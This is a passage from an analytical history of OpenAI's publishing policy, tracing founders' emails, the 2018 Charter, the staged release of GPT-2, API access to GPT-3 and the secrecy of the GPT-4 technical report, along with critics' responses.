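As computing costs rose, another reason for holding research back appeared in the emails. In July 2017, Sutskever reported, among other news from the lab, that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to produce new results in simulated environments. The next day Musk sent him and Brockman an article about China's AI plans, commenting that the Chinese "will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". He thought this might be another reason to change course, and Brockman agreed "100%". The change they then discussed was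 a for-profit hardware company, not a new publishing policy.

Andrej Karpathy made the connection to publishing on 31 January 2018. He had been on OpenAI's founding team, and Musk had hired him away to Tesla the previous June. Earlier that day he had sent Musk figures showing that Google had submitted 83 papers to a leading deep-learning conference, while the strongest universities had submitted 20 to 30 each. Musk then told OpenAI's leaders that they were on "a path of certain failure relative to Google".

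Karpathy argued that progress in AI came mainly from computing power, data and infrastructure, while the core algorithms had changed little since the 1990s. Anyone could quickly reimplement an algorithmic advance from a paper, he reasoned, and the organisation with the most computers would benefit most. A lab that could not compete with Google but kept doing open research might therefore "be making things worse and helping them out 'for free'". Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman the next morning with the words "Andrej is exactly right", though he was mainly endorsing Karpathy's proposal to attach OpenAI to Tesla.

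This argument doesn't depend on a hard takeoff or on the technology being dangerous, and it leads to a different policy. A lab worried about danger can keep publishing harmless work, and can even publish how it made a system once others have learned to build one safely. But if the lab's concern is competition from Google, it should immediately start withholding anything useful that Google could copy, and continue for as long as Google is richer. Neither Sutskever nor Brockman accepted Karpathy's point in the published emails, but both had received it two months before OpenAI issued the Charter.

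In his reply to Musk on 31 January, Brockman commented on the conference figures: "We don't encourage paper writing, and so paper acceptance isn't a measure we optimize." The launch post he co-signed in December 2015 had promised that researchers would be strongly encouraged to publish. The two statements don't flatly contradict each other, because the launch post counted blog posts and code as publishing. Brockman also had a motive to play down papers, since he was defending his record to an impatient donor, and in the same email he said he wanted OpenAI to keep other labs "honest and open via leading by example". Still, by his own account, the lab no longer encouraged a practice that its founders had advertised to recruits, and he said so in a private email.

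### The Charter's publishing clause

On 2 April 2018 Altman sent a draft of the Charter to Musk, who had left the board in February, and asked for his thoughts before its release the following week. Musk replied in under an hour that it sounded fine. OpenAI changed a few words before publishing it, but none in the clause on research.

The clause comes at the end, under the heading "Cooperative orientation". OpenAI commits to providing public goods that help society through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. At that time these included "publishing most of our AI research", but OpenAI predicts that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards will become more important.

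This is close to Bostrom's distinction between openness that looked safe and openness that might make an AI race closer. It states the safety argument clearly and honestly. Anyone who read it in 2018 learned that OpenAI already withheld some research, that it expected to withhold more, and why.

The clause gives no criterion for what counts as a safety or security concern and sets no limit on how much OpenAI could withhold. OpenAI could have withheld one paper in fifty or every technical detail of its main product, and either would have been consistent with the clause. "Traditional publishing" presumably means papers, which leaves open what would happen to code, data and weights. The clause also doesn't specify who would decide what to withhold. OpenAI had said on its earlier "About" page that it expected to create formal processes for such cases, but the Charter does not mention them. The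 Charter also omits the page's pledge not to keep information private for private benefit.

A short statement of principles can't contain a full release policy, but OpenAI was more specific elsewhere in the same document. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. It said it would settle the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. A comparable sentence on publishing might have said that OpenAI would withhold a model's methods when outside reviewers judged that publishing them would help someone build a weapon. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes this approach, proposing tiers of release that depend on risk assessment and demonstrated safety rather than commercial pressure.

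The Charter describes competition as a danger. OpenAI feared a race that would leave no time for safety precautions, and it presented cooperation as the remedy. A careful reader could have found hints of commercial pressure in the Charter's statements that OpenAI would need "substantial resources" and had to be at "the cutting edge of AI capabilities". "Security" might also have included keeping research away from a hostile government. But a reader could not have learned from any of this that OpenAI might withhold its methods to protect its position against other companies.

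Competition could also be a reason to release a model. In an October 2022 email to the board, which Willison (2026) reproduces from the trial, Altman said OpenAI wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to do so before the company Stability did. He said this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. The safety and security reasons given in the Charter would not have helped anyone predict that argument.

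### Who could have known

| Date | Statement | Who could read it then |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | Altman wants a continuing discussion of what to open-source | Altman and Musk |
| November 2015 | Altman proposes board consent for dangerous releases | Altman, Musk and a lawyer |
| December 2015 | Altman says that all of OpenAI's work will be available to everyone | The public |
| January 2016 | Sutskever expects less openness as AI gets closer | Four founders |
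| March 2016 | Brockman says that OpenAI may delay sharing dangerous technology | Musk, his chief of staff and, if Brockman sent it, Wired |
| About 2017 | OpenAI rules out secrecy for private benefit and expects a process for safety secrecy | The public |
| January 2018 | Karpathy warns that open research helps Google | Musk, Sutskever and Brockman |
| January 2018 | Brockman says that OpenAI doesn't encourage paper writing | Musk, his adviser Shivon Zilis, Altman and Sutskever |
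| April 2018 | OpenAI expects safety and security concerns to reduce publishing | The public |

The public had access to much of the founders' reasoning about safety. By 2017 OpenAI had stated on its website that it might keep dangerous technology private, and in 2018 it added that it expected to publish less. These statements count against a concealed plan to close the lab for safety reasons, because people with such a plan would hardly have posted it on their website. The statements also fit Brockman's promise on Reddit to be open about changes in approach.

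The public had no comparable notice that OpenAI might publish less because of competition. The only argument in these documents for withholding research from a richer competitor is in a private email, and OpenAI's public pledge on competition suggested the opposite. The Charter gave outsiders no reason to expect that argument. The emails show that it had reached two of the people who later approved much less open releases, but not that the founders had adopted it by April 2018 and hidden it.

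Whether OpenAI warned its staff is less clear. None of the statements in the table was addressed to them, and the contracts that might have contained a warning are unpublished. But staff probably heard more than the public did. In September 2017 Zilis reported that Altman was bothered by how much Brockman and Sutskever told the whole team about the talks on a for-profit company. In January 2018, when OpenAI was considering raising money by selling digital tokens, Altman planned to ask the whole team for input because he wanted people to "weigh in early". OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that the document reflected feedback from many people inside and outside the organisation. This is good evidence that staff saw a draft or discussed its principles, but it doesn't show what anyone said about publishing or whether anyone asked how much OpenAI would reduce it.

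The Charter was thus an announcement of the "shorter hours" kind. A reader in 2018 could have foreseen that OpenAI would one day withhold a language model for fear of misuse, and could have asked what else it might withhold, but they could not have foreseen, or objected to, OpenAI selling a product while keeping its size, data and training method private partly because of competitors.

How useful the notice was also depended on when an employee joined. OpenAI had 55 employees in July 2017, and Brockman hoped for 300 by the end of 2019 and 900 a year later. Employees who joined before the Charter was published in April 2018 had taken their jobs when the launch post or the "About" page set out the policy, so they could compare the Charter with an earlier promise. Later recruits had been warned, if they read the Charter, that OpenAI published "most" of its research and would publish less, and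 they had no personal memory of a stronger commitment.

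## Staged release: GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI cited the Charter's publishing clause to explain why it was holding back GPT-2, a language model that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI had trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had approved. When researchers gave it an opening about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued for several paragraphs in the style of a news report and made up a biologist called Dr. Jorge Pérez. The model also sometimes described fires burning under water, and researchers usually needed a few tries to get a good passage.

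GPT-2 came in four sizes. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters (also called weights), more than ten times as many as the GPT model of 2018. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) and published with it a technical paper, code for generating text and the weights of the smallest model, which was about as large as the 2018 one. It withheld the weights of the three larger models, the training code and the dataset.

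| 2019 | Largest model anyone could download | What else OpenAI released |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The paper and the code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a portion of the training data, a simple detector of GPT-2 text |
| August | 774 million | A report on the first six months, a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, an updated report |

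(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

Throughout these months, anyone could read in the paper how large GPT-2 was, how it worked and where its training text came from. OpenAI had disclosed most of its methods but withheld the full model. The timeline in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, November 2019) lists no release of the full dataset or the training code, so both apparently stayed private after the weights came out.

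### How waiting was supposed to help

OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and produce abuse, spam and phishing messages in bulk. It admitted that some researchers could rebuild the model from what it had published. But it thought holding back the weights would limit how many groups could do so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

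In February the company promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and did not say that it would ever release the larger models. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, when it released the second model and explained that the pauses were meant to give people time to study each version and see what happened after its release. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, describes this as a feedback loop in which the lab releases a small model, watches what people do with it, and uses what it learns to decide about the next one. He reads it as an attempt to escape the old problem that a new technology has spread too far to recall by the time anyone knows its effects.

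Staged release works only if people's use of the small model helps predict how they will use the large one. If dangerous uses appear only above a certain size, six months with little sign of misuse of a weaker model is poor evidence that the next one is safe. Other labs also have to refrain from releasing an equivalent model in the meantime.

### What OpenAI learned in nine months

Most of the evidence comes from a paper by Solaiman and colleagues. Nine of its fifteen authors worked at OpenAI, and the others included researchers from two of OpenAI's four partner institutions.

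Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether people believed GPT-2's news stories. In their first study, GPT-2 continued a real New York Times article and a person picked the best of its attempts. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of readers in one group judged the articles credible, compared with 83% for real Times articles. In the post that announced the 774-million-parameter model, OpenAI said such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

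The follow-up study removed the human editor. For each of the three larger models, OpenAI generated 300 stories from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray advertisements. For each model, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the average was 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the largest. The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, although the largest model's best stories did somewhat better, with 19 readers giving it full marks on all three ratings, compared with 14 for the 774-million model. Some readers noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

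This is reasonable evidence that inattentive readers could mistake GPT-2's stories for journalism. It is weaker evidence about the differences between models, since all the stories were generated from the same article and Kreps and McCain surveyed readers at a different time for each model.

In its November announcement, *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI said these scores made it more inclined to release the largest model, because the gain over the 774-million-parameter model seemed low. The gain over the 355-million-parameter model was 0.84 points, more than four times as large. OpenAI was judging this step against the one before it, as happens when a norm shifts gradually, but the step led towards more openness.

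GPT-2's text was hard to detect. OpenAI's simplest detector measured how often words and pairs of words occurred. On an equal mix of web pages and GPT-2 text, where guessing would score 50%, it was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest. Those scores rose to 97% and 93% when GPT-2 could choose only among the 40 most likely words at each point, but someone spreading propaganda wouldn't have to use that limit. In another test, researchers used GPT-2 to recognise its own text, and it was right 83% to 85% of the time. This fell to 76% when the copy generating the text had been trained further on Amazon reviews. The detector that OpenAI released in November, built on a different language model, was right about 95% of the time for the largest GPT-2.

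OpenAI thought that a working detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. If a website receives a million posts a day from real people, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of them would flag 50,000 posts a day. At 0.1%, it would still flag 1,000.

A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined what extremists could do with the model. Its researchers further trained four copies, one each on anarchist, Marxist-Leninist, jihadist and far-right writings, then had each copy repeatedly complete a sentence about the greatest danger facing the world. Across about 50 outputs per copy, the text mostly kept to the vocabulary and arguments of the writings used in training, though the far-right copy at one point called for the destruction of Christianity. The experiment showed that a small team could build a propaganda generator, but it couldn't establish whether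 any extremist group wanted one.

To find out who might want to misuse GPT-2, OpenAI staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. They found people discussing misuse, but almost no plans and no sign of anyone writing code for it. The participants seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the interest to media coverage of the February announcement, so OpenAI's warning had itself drawn some would-be abusers to the subject. They acknowledged that this method could not detect governments or sophisticated criminals, the groups most able to use the model. They knew of several governments that had experimented with it.

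OpenAI's partners agreed to report on their research every four weeks, to send manuscripts to OpenAI 30 days before submitting them, and to publish only with its written approval, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. The other two partners, the Universities of Oregon and Texas, studied bias and detection. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warned that under such arrangements, outside auditors may fear losing early access if they report something unflattering. It proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets a model early.

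### The replications

Several groups soon had models of their own, and they disagreed about what to do with them.

In late May a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI published Grover, a model built to write fake news. Readers rated its propaganda more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. The team followed OpenAI in holding back the largest version, but sent it to researchers who asked by email and published the training code. Grover's lead author, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that the biggest danger lay in not releasing such models, because researchers then couldn't prepare defences. Altered copies of Grover could also recognise machine-written news, with 92% accuracy on the team's own models.

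In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had replicated the largest GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He told Shevlane that he had used about $43,000 of computing power, which Google gave him for free. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, explained the risks to him in a call but did not fully convince him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the safety of future AI, then argued that GPT-2 itself was probably not very harmful, but that before much more powerful systems arrived, the field should get used to letting worried developers take their time. Leahy changed his mind at once. His model had also turned out to be far weaker than GPT-2, though he wrote that this did not affect his main arguments and that releasing the model would undermine his message.

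On 22 August, two days after OpenAI's six-month report, Brown University graduate students Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. On standard tests it scored between OpenAI's two largest models. The students had used $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, but Gokaslan said most of it was wasted and a patient person could do the job for under $10,000. In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a slightly larger model that users could steer more easily. The Grover team also released the largest version of its own model, pointing out that similar models were already public.

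Hugging Face, a company committed to open-source AI, said it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. AI21, an Israeli company, did the same out of respect for OpenAI's researchers, although it thought they overestimated the danger of fake news. Nvidia trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published its code but not its weights.

Shevlane estimates that staged release delayed the moment when a malicious person could download something like the full GPT-2 by about four to seven months. This was a modest success, and it depended on the goodwill of people OpenAI didn't control. By September there was little safety reason to keep waiting, because anyone OpenAI refused could use the Brown students' copy. OpenAI acknowledged in November that larger models were already out, and said it had kept to its schedule to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process".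 A senior OpenAI employee also told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision to release the full model.

### The argument with the critics

MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that researchers disagreed about whether the staged release was a smart precaution or a publicity stunt. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under an embargo, which The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator* calls a fairly normal way to announce research. As a result, many stories about an AI too dangerous to release appeared on the same day. The researcher Anima Anandkumar accused the lab of using the danger as clickbait. Zachary Lipton, who studies machine learning, wrote on his blog that OpenAI's worry was plausibly sincere but that the lab had a history of using publicity to promote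 immature work. Clark replied that OpenAI was concerned about impersonation and fake news.

Shevlane explains why no lab could easily have escaped this charge. A developer who warns that its model has a dangerous new capability is also claiming an advance, so colleagues who compete for credit hear a boast. OpenAI was about to set up its for-profit arm, so it also had reason to want attention. But it released the weights for free nine months later, which would have been odd if it meant to sell the model.

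Critics also doubted that the danger was real. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of risks but nothing like a rigorous assessment. EFF also objected to the phrase "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security, where a researcher who finds a software flaw keeps it quiet until the manufacturer has fixed it, then publishes. But no manufacturer can fix fake news, and OpenAI had set no date for publication.

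Lipton thought that GPT-2 was ordinary progress that any of dozens of labs might have made within a month or two, and that withholding it therefore achieved nothing. Six months passed before anyone published an equivalent, but that doesn't quite refute him, because some who could have published one sooner chose to wait.

In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Hugh Zhang (2019) distinguished technologies that destroy from technologies that deceive. He argued that people who know about Photoshop are harder to fool with a doctored photograph, whereas knowing about a nuclear bomb protects no one from it. He concluded that the best defence against fake text was to make everyone familiar with it. He also judged the GPT-2 samples too incoherent for direct misuse, but then added a correction saying that he had linked to the wrong set and that the raw outputs were much closer to OpenAI's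 chosen examples than he had thought. An opposing essay in The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, argued that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

Zhang's comparison applies to readers who want to know whether a text is genuine, but it doesn't account for spam and mass harassment, which can do damage even when everybody knows a machine wrote them.

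The most practical complaint was that withholding the full model hindered research. Zhang argued that scientists need it to check a lab's claims and build on its work. EFF wanted OpenAI to give at least academics access. Shevlane's interviews suggest that withholding it was partly self-defeating, since the Grover team and the Brown students had both wanted to study GPT-2 and built their own models after failing to get adequate access.

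OpenAI responded to much of this. By the end of the year it had published the assessment that EFF found missing and released the weights that Zhang asked for. It also came to agree with part of Lipton's argument. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that secrecy could not be the strategy from then on, because motivated people could replicate the model anyway. But OpenAI never gave academics in general access to the larger models before releasing them to the public.

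### The discussion of publication norms

OpenAI presented its decision in February as an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It hoped the case would start the kind of discussion about publication norms that biologists and computer-security researchers had long been having. In early March, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil-society groups, invited researchers and corporate managers to dinner to discuss whether labs should check papers for malicious uses before publishing them. The guests did not agree. One guest, a leader at a large company's lab, left intending to consider whether the lab's review process should include such a check.

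In June the two organisations began drawing up questions for researchers to ask themselves before publishing, such as why they might regret the decision a year later. Salesforce used an early version before releasing CTRL, and wrote in its paper that the Partnership's experts had drawn on values from across society. Shevlane found that Salesforce had consulted only the Partnership's staff. They signed confidentiality agreements, gave no recommendation and asked Salesforce to make clear that the member organisations had not taken part. Salesforce also kept its answers confidential.

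When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it did not know whether competitors were about to publish something similar. Late in 2019, Solaiman and colleagues asked the field to develop better communication between labs, ways of weighing benefits against risks before publication, and shared arrangements for outside testing, but no body existed to carry out these requests.

### One model or a direction of travel

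The GPT-2 release is a poor example of creeping change. OpenAI departed noticeably from the norm in February and had mostly returned to it by November. In February, both OpenAI and its critics still had the old norm in mind. They compared the decision with the field's ordinary practice, not just with OpenAI's previous release. EFF pointed out that Google had fully released its language model BERT less than six months earlier, and a senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that part of the aim was to "do something different to the default".

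The debate also extended beyond GPT-2. OpenAI said the model might be an early instance of concerns that it expected to grow. Zhang hoped 2019 would not be the year machine learning changed from an open field to a closed one. EFF came closest to predicting what followed. It reasoned that private labs already had commercial reasons to keep data and code to themselves, and that the custom of publishing put social pressure on them to share. If a respected lab broke the custom, EFF argued, others might decide they could too, and the field might come to resemble "an arms race between corporate giants".

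Still, the two sides were mainly arguing about whether a lab should delay releasing weights because strangers might misuse them. OpenAI wrote in August that staged release and sharing with partners would probably be a foundation of responsible publication, and both arrangements still gave outsiders the model. Nobody asked whether a lab might keep a model's size secret or withhold its weights permanently, or do either because of its competitors. EFF's warning touched on competition, but OpenAI had not proposed withholding anything for that reason. People who found the GPT-2 decision reasonable had agreed to a delay of some months because of a stated danger.

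### GPT-2 as a precedent

Policy researchers also came to recommend staged release. In 2021, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* recommended that outside audits take place during a staged release. In 2023, Solaiman cited others who still recommended the tactic, but noted that properly studying a model's social effects can take years.

The large companies followed OpenAI in withholding models, but they did not publish a series of smaller versions or invite a public argument about the decision. In January 2020 Google researchers described a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters and withheld its weights, writing that they were still evaluating the risks and might release it in the coming months. Microsoft announced a 17-billion-parameter model soon afterwards and did not share the weights either. An OpenAI employee attributed this to worries about generated text. Shevlane, who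 could not get interviews with the people behind these projects, says that the companies made such decisions quietly.

OpenAI offered its next language model, GPT-3, through a paid interface in June 2020 rather than repeating the staged release. One member of its policy team described putting models behind such an interface as "unfinished business from GPT-2".

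## Selling access, then withholding methods: GPT-3 to GPT-4

In 2020 OpenAI published a detailed account of how it had built GPT-3, but kept the weights and charged people to use the model on its servers. People couldn't download GPT-3, but they could still learn how to build something like it. In 2023 OpenAI withheld both the weights of GPT-4 and the account of how it had built the model.

### A detailed paper without the weights

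*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, May 2020) described eight versions of GPT-3. The largest had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest GPT-2. The paper listed each version's number of layers, their width and the main training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights shift at each step. OpenAI trained every version on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), using V100 chips in a cluster that Microsoft provided.

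*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* also gave the proportions of GPT-3's training text. About 60% came from a filtered crawl of the web, 22% from a larger version of the Reddit-linked pages behind GPT-2, 16% from books and 3% from Wikipedia. It identified the books only as "two internet-based books corpora", labelled Books1 and Books2. Two years earlier, *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* had named the book collection used to train the first GPT.

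Training the largest version took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations per second for a whole day. A reader could check this, because training a model of this kind takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ calculations

That matches the 3,640 petaflop/s-days to within 1%. It also means a lab that publishes both a model's size and the amount of its training text reveals roughly how much computing it used.

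A team with enough money could rebuild GPT-3 from this information, and Meta more or less did. In May 2022, two years after GPT-3 came out, Meta offered researchers the weights of OPT-175B, a model of the same size.

The way users could give GPT-3 new tasks also made access worth paying for. To get the first GPT to do a new task, a user had to train it further on examples of that task, which changes the weights and so requires a copy of them. With GPT-3, a user could type a few worked examples ahead of the question. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-3 was right 76% of the time with no examples and 86% with several. Because typing examples didn't change the weights, one copy on OpenAI's servers could do different jobs for different customers.

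### Why OpenAI sold access

OpenAI opened its API to a limited group of customers on 11 June 2020. The API, or application programming interface, let a customer's program send text to OpenAI's servers and get text back. In the announcement, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for doing this "instead of open-sourcing the models", in this order: revenue, the cost of running the models and control over misuse.

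The revenue would help pay for research, safety and policy work. This reason does require keeping the weights private, since anyone with a copy could have offered the same service without paying OpenAI.

On cost, OpenAI argued that the models were so large and expensive to run that only bigger companies could have used a download. It hoped the API would bring the models to smaller businesses. That is a good reason to offer an API, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI couldn't offer a download as well. In 2018, OpenAI had treated expense as a reason to release a model. In its post on the first GPT, it said that training had taken a month on eight graphics chips and that it was releasing the model "so others can avoid it".

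OpenAI's safety reason for keeping GPT-3's weights private was control over misuse, and it was a serious one. OpenAI could cut off a customer who used the API for spam, harassment or radicalisation. Before a customer's application could go live, OpenAI reviewed how open-ended it was, who would use it and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI could do none of this once people had the weights. But the argument is much weaker for the small versions of GPT-3, which OpenAI also kept private. One had 1.3 billion parameters, slightly fewer than the GPT-2 model that anyone could already download. OpenAI could have released the series in order of size, starting with the smallest model, as it had with GPT-2, and stopped when it became worried.

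In 2020, OpenAI openly listed revenue first among its reasons for selling access to GPT-3. It quoted that reason again, along with misuse, in a later comment to a US government agency on open weights. It did not mention competitors in 2020. If it had been worried about them copying GPT-3, it probably would not have published how it built the model two weeks before giving its reasons.

Selling a product was a change of plan for OpenAI. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI wrote that building a product to cover its costs "would mean changing our focus" and that it intended to license some of its technology instead, according to TechTalks. It launched a product within a year. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) began by pointing out that OpenAI had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell it.

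The word "release" also changed meaning. In 2019 OpenAI used it to mean putting a model online for download. In June 2020 it wrote of releasing models "via an API" and broadening access over time. Access could broaden in stages, as it had when OpenAI released larger and larger versions of GPT-2, but this time customers would not have the weights at the end. OpenAI explained why it wasn't open-sourcing these models, but not whether it ever expected to open-source its best models again, which was the larger change.

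### The Microsoft licence

On 22 September 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that it had agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products and services. Microsoft (2020) described the deal the same day as an agreement to "exclusively license" the model, and wrote in the same post of democratising AI. OpenAI's statement doesn't contain the word "exclusive". Both companies said the API would continue as before, so InfoQ's *Microsoft Obtains Exclusive License for GPT-3 AI Model* (2020) put Microsoft's term in quotation marks.

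A Microsoft spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company's licence gave it "unique access to the code behind the GPT-3 model". So other customers could send questions to GPT-3, but only Microsoft could build the technology directly into its own software.

OpenAI had shared unreleased weights before, in 2019, with research institutions that agreed to study GPT-2's risks and report back. The 2020 recipient, Microsoft, had invested $1 billion in OpenAI. The licence is compatible with the worry about misuse, since Microsoft could guard a model about as well as OpenAI could, but it means that OpenAI had granted the closest access on commercial grounds. OpenAI had given some notice of this in 2019, when it announced that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for commercialising its technology, though "preferred" did not imply that the licence would be exclusive.

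### Structured access and its critics

Shevlane, who had interviewed researchers about GPT-2, calls arrangements like the API "structured access", in which the developer keeps the model and lets outsiders use it in controlled ways. Supporters point out that a service, unlike published weights, can change as people learn more. The developer can tighten the rules or give trusted researchers deeper access than ordinary customers get.

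Much of the criticism concerns who controls access. OpenAI's programme for academics had tens of thousands of applicants by September 2020. The company started with what it called a very limited number of researchers and gave priority to work on fairness and representation. Those are worthwhile subjects, but OpenAI chose them, and scientists with other questions about GPT-3 had to wait or do without access.

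A developer can also shut down a model offered as a service, whereas anyone who has downloaded a model can still use it to rerun experiments years later. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users of Codex, its model for writing computer code, three days' notice that it would shut the model down, although many published papers had relied on it. After researchers protested, OpenAI kept it available for research.

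Outside testers also can't learn what a model's training data contained, or how the model would behave in a situation nobody thought to try, because sending it questions reveals only how it answers those questions. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 partly made up for this. Researchers who couldn't examine the model's weights could at least read what had gone into them and build a rough substitute for the data. Structured access is easier to defend when the developer also publishes its methods, but it doesn't require the developer to do so.

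### Between GPT-3 and GPT-4

For two years OpenAI kept publishing its methods while it sold access to its models. It gave the size of Codex, 12 billion parameters, in a 2021 paper and explained how it had collected the training code from public repositories. In early 2022 it described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions better, and explained in some detail how contractors had written and ranked answers and how it had trained the model on their judgements. Other labs learned a good deal about human feedback from that paper. In September 2022 OpenAI even released the weights of Whisper, a model that turns speech into text.

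OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with a blog post and no paper. OpenAI wrote that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected data, and had started from a model in its "GPT-3.5" series. It did not give that model's size or describe its training text.

OpenAI had therefore stopped reporting these facts about its main text model before GPT-4, without announcing a policy or giving a reason. The omission was easy to miss because OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a free "research preview", and anyone curious about the method could read the InstructGPT paper. This is the only point in the GPT series where the change looks like drift.

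### What OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. In a short passage on scope, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a Transformer-style model, like its predecessors. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token in a document, using publicly available and licensed data, and then adjusted it with human feedback. The report gives no further details about the architecture (including the model's size), hardware, computing power, dataset construction, training method or similar matters, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

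The section on predicting GPT-4's performance illustrates how this worked in practice. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, and it tends to fall in a regular way as the computing power *C* increases. OpenAI fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c

to small models, where *c* is the error that would remain however much computing one used. The small models had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. This is a useful result for safety, because it suggests that a lab can foresee some things about a model before training it. But OpenAI drew the chart in units where GPT-4's computing power equals 1. A reader learns that one model used a ten-thousandth of what another used, and not how much either of them used.

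OpenAI was more forthcoming about what GPT-4 could do. It published a long system card on risks such as disinformation and cybersecurity, along with scores on dozens of exams. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 ranked around the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%. OpenAI also checked whether exam questions had appeared in the training data, and admitted that parts of one well-known set of tests had been included by accident. Outsiders had to take these checks on trust because they knew almost nothing about the training data.

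The two reasons, competition and safety, don't apply equally to every detail OpenAI withheld. Knowing GPT-4's size would not have helped a fraudster, who had no means of training such a model. It might have helped a rival lab, and OpenAI could argue that helping rivals speeds up a dangerous race, which would make the competitive reason partly a safety reason too. It is harder to see a safety reason for refusing to say what kinds of text were in the dataset.

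### Competition now, safety later

Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the secrecy was mainly because "it is simply a competitive environment", as Kahn (2023) reported the day after GPT-4's launch. He said OpenAI did not want commercial rivals to copy the model quickly, and that safety would become a reason to limit information in the future, when models were more capable.

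He ranked the reasons the same way in an interview with The Verge. Vincent's *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research* quotes him as saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly everyone at OpenAI a very long time to develop, and that many companies wanted to do the same thing. Two interviews in the same week, by different reporters, are good evidence that this was OpenAI's considered view and not a slip.

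Vincent also asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research. Sutskever replied, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He said that open-sourcing AI made no sense if it was going to become unbelievably potent, and that this would be obvious to everyone within a few years.

That answer overstates how much his mind had changed, since he had emailed the other founders in January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as advanced AI came closer. He had not predicted the reason, because the email did not mention commercial rivals.

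OpenAI's Charter did not give competition as a reason to publish less. Protecting a product from competitors also looks very much like the secrecy for private benefit that OpenAI's website had once ruled out.

### The reaction to GPT-4

The most widely shared complaint came from Ben Schmidt, a vice-president at the data-mapping company Nomic AI, who posted the paragraph from the report on the day the report appeared. He argued in the thread that people need to know what a model learned from to judge where not to use it, and he later reposted the thread in *Calling it shut on OpenAI* (Schmidt, 2023). He told Vincent that he wouldn't trust a self-driving car trained without snow.

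Schmidt could point to what earlier disclosures had made possible. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training text, but it explained how it had gathered the pages, so others built an open copy. Schmidt's company had mapped that copy and a similar reconstruction of GPT-3's data and found plenty of awful material in both, but nobody could attempt the same for GPT-4.

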